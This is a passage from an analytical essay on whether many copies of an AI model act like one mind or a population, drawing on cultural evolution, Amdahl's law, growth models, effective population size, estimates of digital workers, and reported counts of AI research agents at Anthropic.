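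*Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* reports that boiling, baking or frying fresh roots usually leaves at least half of the cyanide, probably because heat disables the plant enzymes that break down the poisonous compounds. Traditional fermentation lets these enzymes and microbes work, and removes more than 90 per cent of the cyanide, according to *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots*. Someone who knew nothing about the chemistry could not have deduced this by thinking harder, so people had to try different methods and see what happened to those who ate the result.

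Suppose the harm from a bad recipe takes ten years to appear. A village that tests one recipe at a time can test ten in a century, while a hundred villages that each test different ones can test a thousand. More thinking might help the villagers choose better recipes, but it would not make the results arrive sooner.

Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend about a quarter of the day detoxifying cassava. Henrich argues that individuals would hardly ever have worked out the link between cassava and slow poisoning, and he uses the practice as evidence that people often copy traditions without understanding them. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, reply that people get much of the feedback quickly. The first steps make the root less bitter and prevent immediate sickness. The last step, leaving the cassava for a few days, takes little effort and gives the bread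 a sour taste and a texture that the Tukanoans like.

Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may have acquired this taste because they already made bread that way. If taste did guide the process, a few careful cooks could have learned much of it within their own lifetimes, and the example would be weaker evidence that a large population is needed. But the cooks would still have had to taste the bread, and no amount of computation can replace that.

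### One mind with many laboratories

A defender of the reduction claim can reply that one AI could direct a thousand laboratories and read all their results, and this is largely right. A single planner could assign recipes to the hundred villages, collect the same thousand results, and ensure that no two villages tested the same recipe. Modern instruments help even more, because a chemist can measure the cyanide in a root without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

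In this case, the number of experiments matters more than the number of minds. Ten thousand instances with one laboratory between them may learn less about the world than one instance with a hundred laboratories. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the related point that research in general may need equipment and laboratories as well as researchers.

The theorem that a central decision maker does at least as well as a network assumes that no new signals arrive from outside. If every laboratory reported everything to the planner, the planner would again have all the information. Even then, the planner's blind spots would affect every laboratory. The wars, epidemics and bad harvests that Henrich mentioned also give people in different places information that nobody planned to collect. A central AI would learn from these events only if people or instruments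 reported them, including details that seemed unimportant at the time.

### Speed and number

Even when no experiments are needed, a thousand steps in sequence are not interchangeable with a thousand in parallel. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do but much faster, from collective superintelligence, which gets its ability from many lesser minds working together. A thousand instances of an AI system and one instance running a thousand times as fast may use the same amount of computation per day, but they are good at different things.

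Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, shows why. If a share s of some work has to happen in sequence and N workers can divide the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

If a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence, a thousand workers finish it 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of workers could finish it more than ten times as fast.

The formula does not specify why some of the work can't be divided. Each step of a proof may need the previous one, in which case a faster thinker would help. Or everyone may be waiting for an experiment, and thinking faster would not shorten the wait. For example, a project might take one worker 100 days, with 60 spent on thinking that others could share, 30 on thinking that must happen in sequence, and 10 on waiting for an experiment.

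| Arrangement | Divisible thinking | Sequential thinking | Waiting | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| A thousand workers | 0.06 | 30 | 10 | 40.06 |
| One worker, a thousand times as fast | 0.06 | 0.03 | 10 | 10.09 |

All three arrangements involve 90 days' worth of thinking at normal speed, so they use the same compute. But the thousand workers finish only 2.5 times as fast as one, while the fast worker finishes 9.9 times as fast. This is because the thousand workers cannot do steps that depend on each other at the same time, whereas the fast worker can do all of their tasks in turn. For the same reason, sequential attempts gained more than simultaneous ones in the extension of Henrich's model.

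When a project has a deadline, then, running a mind faster helps at least as much as adding minds in the same proportion, provided that the minds are equally good and the larger group is no more varied. This favours one fast mind over many slower ones, but it also means that total compute is not enough to predict when a project will finish. In practice, developers can't always trade number for speed, because running a model faster usually uses its chips less efficiently, and a given model can only run so fast.

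### More people, more ideas

Economists have studied the effect of numbers on discovery over much longer periods. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed a model in which each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, since one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for others. If g measures how inventive each person is, then

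growth rate of technology = g × population.

In Kremer's model, twice as many people produce twice the rate of technological growth. Kremer also assumed that for most of history, better technology allowed more people to survive instead of making each of them richer. The extra people produced more inventions, which supported a still larger population, so growth accelerated. He found that until recent times, world population tended to grow faster when it was larger.

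He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This fits the model, but there were only a few regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

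In Kremer's model, people contribute only chances to invent, which supports the reduction claim's first premise. One mind with as many equally good chances as a whole population would improve technology at the same rate. But the model doesn't account for two people having the same idea.

The economist Charles Jones, who is not the Jones who studied inventors' patents, allowed for duplication in a growth model he published in 1995. He had noticed that the number of American researchers had grown about fivefold since 1950 without a lasting rise in economic growth. His equation is

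new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ.

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ measures whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent λ, the parallel penalty, measures how research output grows as more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, output grows in proportion to the number of researchers and there is no penalty, but if λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as many ideas.

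Jones's evidence did not establish the value of λ, because growth could also have failed to rise if new ideas were getting harder to find. The two explanations have different implications for AI, because better organisation might reduce duplication among researchers, but a shortage of easy ideas would affect a single mind as much as a large group.

### Slow and fast corporations

The parallel penalty became important in a debate about how much AI could speed up AI research. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes three hypothetical companies with the same total computing power for research but very different amounts of labour.

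| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | That of the median employee at a leading AI company | Mixed | Among the world's best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think fifty times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much worse SlowCorp would do than NormalCorp. They argue that anyone who expects SlowCorp to do much worse should also expect AutomatedCorp to do much better than NormalCorp. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about twenty times as fast as NormalCorp.

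The comparison allows for extra researchers becoming less useful as their number grows. NormalCorp therefore has only five times as many staff as SlowCorp, while AutomatedCorp has fifty times as many as NormalCorp. With a λ of 0.7 for the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and 0.3 for the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, each step is worth about a threefold gain.

One participant in the debate over the post used a λ of 0.4, a strong penalty but milder than the 0.3 for the second step. The gain from fifty times as many workers would then be

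50^0.4 ≈ 4.8,

so 50 times the workers would be worth about as much as making the existing workers five times as fast. The next table shows the effect of other values, along with the increase in workers needed to match a fiftyfold increase in speed.

| λ | Gain from 50 times the workers | Workers needed to match 50 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 times | 50 times |
| 0.7 | 15 times | about 270 times |
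| 0.4 | 4.8 times | about 17,700 times |
| 0.3 | 3.2 times | about 460,000 times |

With a λ of 0.4, AutomatedCorp gets much more of its advantage from its researchers' speed than from their number, so its headcount of 200,000 is a poor measure of its research power. But the calculation assumes that speed has no diminishing returns, which would be false if the researchers spent much of their time waiting for experiments.

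One objection is that extra labour may be useless without more of something else. A farmer with a fixed amount of land gains little from a hundred times more water, though losing most of the water would ruin the harvest. Greenblatt and Lifland answer that AI researchers kept making progress while their computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years, so progress doesn't seem to require a narrow balance between labour and compute.

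A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that this history tests the wrong quantity. The real limit might be how many experiments a company can run close to the size of the largest models, which has not grown in the same way. Someone replied that AutomatedCorp could choose to build smaller models, which would allow many more experiments near its chosen size. Whether that would work depends on how much progress the company would give up by keeping its models small, which nobody in the exchange could measure.

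### Copies of one researcher

Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that their AI researchers are as diverse as they need to be. Without that assumption, it matters whether copies of one researcher duplicate each other's work more than different researchers would.

The case for copies begins with a company that can either copy its best researcher or hire more people. Talented people are scarce, so later recruits will tend to be less able than earlier ones, while every copy is as good as the original. The copies would start with the same training and ideas, but they could study different subjects and work on different problems. On this view, a hundred copies might do nearly a hundred times as much research as one.

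Critics accept that a few copies might be nearly that productive, but not that thousands would be. A company staffed entirely by copies of one person would have all of that person's blind spots, and probably nobody would challenge them. A thousand AI groups might therefore produce only twenty distinct insights, each found fifty times.

Some of this duplication is easy to prevent. Suppose there are a hundred promising experiments and a hundred researchers each pick one at random. They will cover only about 63 experiments, because some researchers will make the same choice. If they share a list and cross off experiments as they start them, they will cover all hundred. Copies that can't communicate might do worse than random, since they may all prefer the same experiment, but with a shared list they would also cover all hundred.

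Copies of a researcher will not run a promising experiment if none of them thinks to put it on their list. They should therefore be most useful when the tasks are already known, as in much programming and testing, and least useful when someone needs an idea that the original researcher would never have.

We can't tell from estimates of λ in human research whether λ would be higher or lower for AI copies than for people. When researchers measure labour by counting heads, λ may include the lower ability of later recruits and the effort of coordinating them, as well as duplicated work. Copying an AI system removes the loss of ability and may make coordination easier, but it may increase duplicated work.

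### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024 an interviewer asked them to imagine that AI had replaced each employee with thirty equally skilled copies, each thinking thirty times as fast, so that together they did 900 times as much thinking. The company would have extra computers to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

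| Researcher | Estimate of AI progress | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' progress in 4 or 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 years' progress in 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 10 years' progress in 1 or 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

The estimates also changed with the period. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times as fast and the rest more slowly, while researcher 5 expected progress to be faster over ten years than over three. These are guesses from five people whom the interviewers knew or could reach through colleagues. Forethought warns that these five may be more inclined than others to expect fast progress.

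Duplication can't explain why the estimates are so far below 900. Even if λ is 0.4, thirty times as many workers produce a 3.9-fold gain, and thirty times the speed raises this to about 117-fold. One researcher warned that extra workers might be hard to coordinate and might create more work for one another, as when programmers have to review each other's code. But most of the researchers thought the main constraint would be the time needed to run experiments.

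We can use Amdahl's law to estimate how large that constraint would have to be. If thinking becomes 117 times as fast and experiments stay the same speed, a threefold overall speed-up would imply that experiments now take about 33 per cent of the time, and a twentyfold speed-up would imply about 4 per cent. If there were no duplication, thinking would be 900 times as fast, but the shares would be almost the same, at 33 and 5 per cent. On these assumptions, the dispute over copies matters much less than the dispute over experiments.

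In AI research, most experiments are computer runs, so compute can produce experimental results as well as thought. But thinking about an experiment doesn't provide its result, and two companies with equal total compute can divide it very differently between thinking and running experiments. Researchers in other fields also have to wait for physical experiments. One researcher gave robotics, protein folding and fusion as examples, and suggested using the extra thinking to design laboratories that give faster feedback.

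The researchers also disagreed about how far thinking can reduce the need for large experiments. Researcher 1 thought that moving experiments to smaller models wherever possible would speed them up by only 5 per cent, while researcher 3 thought it would make them ten times as fast. Small experiments need little computing power, and AI workers could write the code for many more of them. But some methods work only on large models. One researcher's example was training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-2. A company that tested this method only on small models might wrongly discard it, however many AI workers analysed the results.

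## How to count a population of AI systems

Forecasts of what AI workers could achieve usually begin with an estimate of how many there could be. Companies can start and stop instances at will, so instead of counting them, forecasters divide a total amount of computation by the amount needed to do one person's work. The result varies enormously depending on how they measure one person's work.

### Seven million digital workers

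In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Epoch AI applied this method to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI first estimated GPT-5's daily token output in two ways.

1. From chips: OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations per day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
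2. From use: ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages per day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for customers who reach the model through their own software gives 20 trillion.

Combining these gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens per day. People think at around 380 words per minute, and a token is about three quarters of a word, so an eight-hour workday of thought comes to about 240,000 tokens. On that basis, GPT-5 did the work of 80 million people.

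But a token from GPT-5 may accomplish less than a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also used tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. An eight-hour day would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

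Some earlier estimates divided the available computation by the computation of a brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's chips could match only about 100,000 brains.

| One worker's daily use | Number of workers |
|---|---|
| Eight hours of thought (240,000 tokens) | 80 million |
| Eight hours of software tasks, low estimate (800,000 tokens) | 24 million |
| Eight hours of software tasks, high estimate (8 million tokens) | 2.4 million |
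| A brain's operations, day and night | 100,000 |

Epoch AI says its estimate of 7 million is about 500 times the brain figure of 100,000, but it is only 70 times as large. The brain figure is also for brains that work around the clock. If they worked eight hours a day, it would be about 350,000, a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate.

These inputs date from around September 2025 and are already old. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

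Estimates for models that don't exist yet differ far more. Suppose that in 2030 a company trains a model with 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations over 100 days and runs it on the same chips, which perform 2.2 × 10²² operations per second. Suppose also that one worker needs 10 words, or 13.3 tokens, per second, a generous allowance for everything a person reads, writes and thinks. The number of workers then depends on how many operations the model needs per token.

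| Assumption about running costs | Number of workers |
|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in proportion to training compute, starting from GPT-3 | 7,800 |
| The same, starting from GPT-4 | 52,000 |
| 102 million H100-equivalent chips each produce 2.56 tokens per second | 20 million |
| One worker needs as many operations as a brain | 22 million |
| Cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion |

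The highest figure is almost 800,000 times the lowest. In the first two rows, a larger training run adds no workers, because the company's computing power and the computation per token grow by the same factor. In the last row, the computation per token stays the same while the company's computing power grows about 9,000-fold, so the number of workers does too. The true number is probably between these extremes, since developers usually spend a larger training budget partly on a larger model and partly on more text, and they also find more efficient ways to run models.

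It is also uncertain how many tokens equal one person's work. The token-based figures rise about elevenfold if one worker needs only as many tokens as an average person can type, and fall a thousandfold if the model needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person to do the same work. A company that rented most of the world's chips could also run far more workers than one that used only its own.

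### What such a figure measures

These are estimates of labour capacity. Epoch AI says its figure of 7 million workers applies only to tasks that AI can already do, and that OpenAI could not replace 7 million employees. For those tasks, a count of workers is useful because it allows comparisons with human staff and wages. By Epoch AI's figures, an hour of debugging might cost $50 to $100 if an engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does.

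The number of workers is almost no guide to the number of independent sources of ideas. If engineers halved the tokens that GPT-5 needs per task, the number of workers would double without adding a new point of view. The number would stay the same if OpenAI gave half its chips to a second model with different training and the same efficiency, even though the system would gain another source of ideas.

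The figure also does not distinguish between speed and number. If the parallel penalty λ is 0.4 and there are no diminishing returns to speed, 700,000 workers at ten times normal speed would produce about four times as much research as seven million at normal speed.

### Effective population size

Geneticists have a similar problem, because the number of animals in a population is often a poor guide to how it will evolve. They instead use the effective population size, an idea that *The propagation of a cultural or biological trait by neutral genetic drift* traces to Wright's work in 1931.

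Geneticists compare a real population with an ideal one in which every parent has the same chance of leaving offspring, so luck alone determines which genes spread. Chance changes in gene frequencies, called drift, are larger in small populations, where many variants soon disappear. The effective population size, Nₑ, is the size of the ideal population that would drift at the same rate as the real one.

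Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, illustrate the idea with two populations. One has always had 500 members, so its effective size is 500. The other has 1,000 members now, but ten generations ago it briefly fell to 10. Small generations have a disproportionate influence because the calculation averages reciprocals:

Nₑ = 10/(9/1000 + 1/10) ≈ 92.

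If a tenth of learners invent something new and the rest copy at random, the population of 500 should have about 223 variants of a cultural trait and the population of 1,000 only 41. There are about 8 billion people, but the genetic effective size of the human species is around 10,000.

For a population of constant size N,

Nₑ = (N − 1)/σ²,

where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring that each member leaves. In culture, the "offspring" are the learners who copy a person. If everyone has the same chance of being a model, σ² is about 1 and Nₑ is about N. If only R people serve as models in each generation, Deffner and colleagues show that σ² is (N − 1)/R, so Nₑ = R. A thousand potters who all learn from ten masters have an effective size of 10, and with one master it would be 1.

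In Henrich's model, everyone copies the single best toolmaker, so this formula gives an Nₑ of 1 whether there are ten learners or ten thousand, even though ten may lose a skill that ten thousand would improve. Nₑ doesn't reflect this difference because drift depends on how many people are copied, while improvement in the model depends on how many learners make an attempt.

Henrich's "effective" number is therefore a different quantity: the pool of learners who interact. *Model 9* likewise calls his N the effective population size. Deffner and colleagues object to defining effective size as the number of people who share information. They say this number is closer to what geneticists call the breeding population. How people learn from one another also matters.

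In *Effective population size and cultural evolution*, Premo describes a simulation that makes Henrich's quantity more precise. The effect of N comes from the absolute number of learners who try to copy the most skilled member of the older generation. If most people learn only from their parents, a large village may have few such learners. Deffner and colleagues report that Premo's simulations, which also included a model by Shennan, showed that selection can weaken the link between head count and improvement in skill.

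A population can also have different effective sizes for different traits. Suppose the children of a village learn words from everyone but pottery from two masters. The village's effective size might be several hundred for words but is only two for pottery.

Even for one trait, a population's effective size can depend on how it is measured. If villagers also learn from visitors, two learners are less likely to have copied the same person, so one standard measure of effective size rises. A measure based on how much the frequencies of variants fluctuate does not rise, because the number of learners is the same. In Deffner and colleagues' simulations, a preference for rare variants reduced effective size but increased diversity, and a little migration between two groups greatly increased diversity without changing effective size.

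Instances of one model have an effective population size of 1 for anything in the model's weights. Their effective size for what they learn from one another's notes depends on whose notes they read. If they all start from the best result so far, their effective size for drift is 1, although each extra attempt still improves the chance of a better result.

### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. This is a count of running instances, some of which may be idle. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 per cent of delays in sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, came from agents waiting for a person.

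Hours of work are another possible unit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the agents that employees work with directly were working six times as many hours as the employees. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck, since even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

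Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of these figures measures how different the agents' ideas are.

The next table gives further counts from the formulas for partly dependent searchers. It assumes that all 30,000 agents run on one model and are equally able, with a parallel penalty λ of 0.4 and a correlation between attempts ρ of 0.5. These two values are illustrative, since nobody has published measurements of either for Anthropic's agents.

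| What the number is for | Illustrative count | With other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Running instances | 30,000 | – |
| Parallel research labour | 62 | 22 if λ = 0.3, about 1,360 if λ = 0.7 |
| Searchers for one best result | about 330 | about 5,000 if ρ = 0.2, about 6 if ρ = 0.9 |
| Judges whose answers someone averages | 2 | 5 if ρ = 0.2, 1.1 if ρ = 0.9 |
| Safeguards against a flaw they all share | 1 | – |

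The labour figure is 30,000^0.4, or about 62. It means that the agents together produce as much research as one of them working 62 times as fast. It is not a count of employees. If the agents were doing 30,000 unrelated chores, they would not duplicate each other's work, and the figure would be close to 30,000.

The figure for searchers assumes that the quality of attempts follows a bell curve. The best of 30,000 independent attempts is then expected to be 4.11 standard deviations above average. With ρ = 0.5, this falls to 2.91, about the same as the best of 330 independent attempts. If quality instead had the long upper tail of Henrich's model, the agents would be worth about 1,500 independent searchers. The figures of 330 and 1,500 both assume that a test can reliably identify the best attempt.

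The last row concerns flaws that every copy has. If a gap in training prevents a model from noticing a certain kind of security hole, 30,000 copies of the model will miss it just as one would. Soni reports that Anthropic screens every action before its agents carry it out, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Such a screen adds protection against a shared flaw only if the screen doesn't have the same flaw.

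These counts can't be converted directly into faster progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Factors other than agents, such as more chips or staff, may have contributed to the increase. Outsiders will find it difficult to separate these causes because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

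Estimates also differ on how much extra labour it takes to double the pace. Anthropic once estimated that it would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets that as working about forty times as fast, and guesses that five times as fast would be enough.

### Whether to keep the word "population"

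Despite these conflicting counts, AI systems can be called a population even if copies of one model are very alike. Their similarity is the usual reason given for reporting only compute, but human populations are correlated too, since people go to similar schools, read the same books and follow the same fashions. If the correlation between people's attempts were 0.1, another illustrative value, then by the same formulas 30,000 people would be worth only about 10 independent judges and 12,000 independent searchers. We would still call them a population, just as geneticists still count 8 billion people in a species with an effective size of 10,000.

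A better reason to report compute is that the number of agents is partly arbitrary. An engineer can split one agent's job among ten smaller agents, which multiplies the count by ten but may barely change the work. People don't divide this way, so correlation among humans doesn't refute this argument.

Measuring only the compute used to run agents, however, would miss differences that matter for invention. Suppose Anthropic replaced its 30,000 agents with 1,000 agents on each of thirty separately trained models, without changing the total compute used to run them. If the models' biases were independent, the number of independent judges would rise from 2 to 60. Real models share many errors, so the gain would be smaller, and training thirty models would take more compute than training one.

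Another option is to use the word only for labour, as Epoch AI does with "digital workers". Correlation among humans is no objection to this use, because employers count their staff without asking how alike they are. But people soon use the number for other purposes. Epoch AI compares its 7 million workers with the roughly 10,000 employees of leading AI companies when it discusses how AI might speed up AI research. That is 700 times as many workers, but with λ at 0.4 they would do only about 14 times as much research, even if each were as good a researcher as a person. The phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei used for millions of instances of one powerful model, goes further by suggesting a country's variety of minds, which an estimate of labour can't establish.

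A short list of numbers, each for a stated purpose, avoids that confusion. It also best answers the objection about people, because anyone can calculate the same list for a human group. With the illustrative values above, 30,000 agents are worth 2 independent judges and 30,000 people are worth 10, a fivefold difference. Comparing the agents' 2 with a head count of 30,000 people would make the difference look 15,000-fold. For searchers, the difference is about 37-fold.

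The list depends on values nobody has measured for research agents, so figures such as 62 and 330 look more exact than they are. A company could instead publish the facts behind them: how many instances it runs, how much compute they use, how many separately trained models they run on, and which agents see one another's results. Others could then calculate the remaining numbers as ranges. This approach seems better than compute or a labour count alone for questions about invention, but a labour count is enough for questions about wages or staffing.

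Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things for companies to report: how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. A measure of how much the agents' ideas overlap would be a useful fourth. For example, a company could give the same unsolved problems to a hundred agents and a hundred human researchers, all working separately, and count how many different workable proposals each group made.
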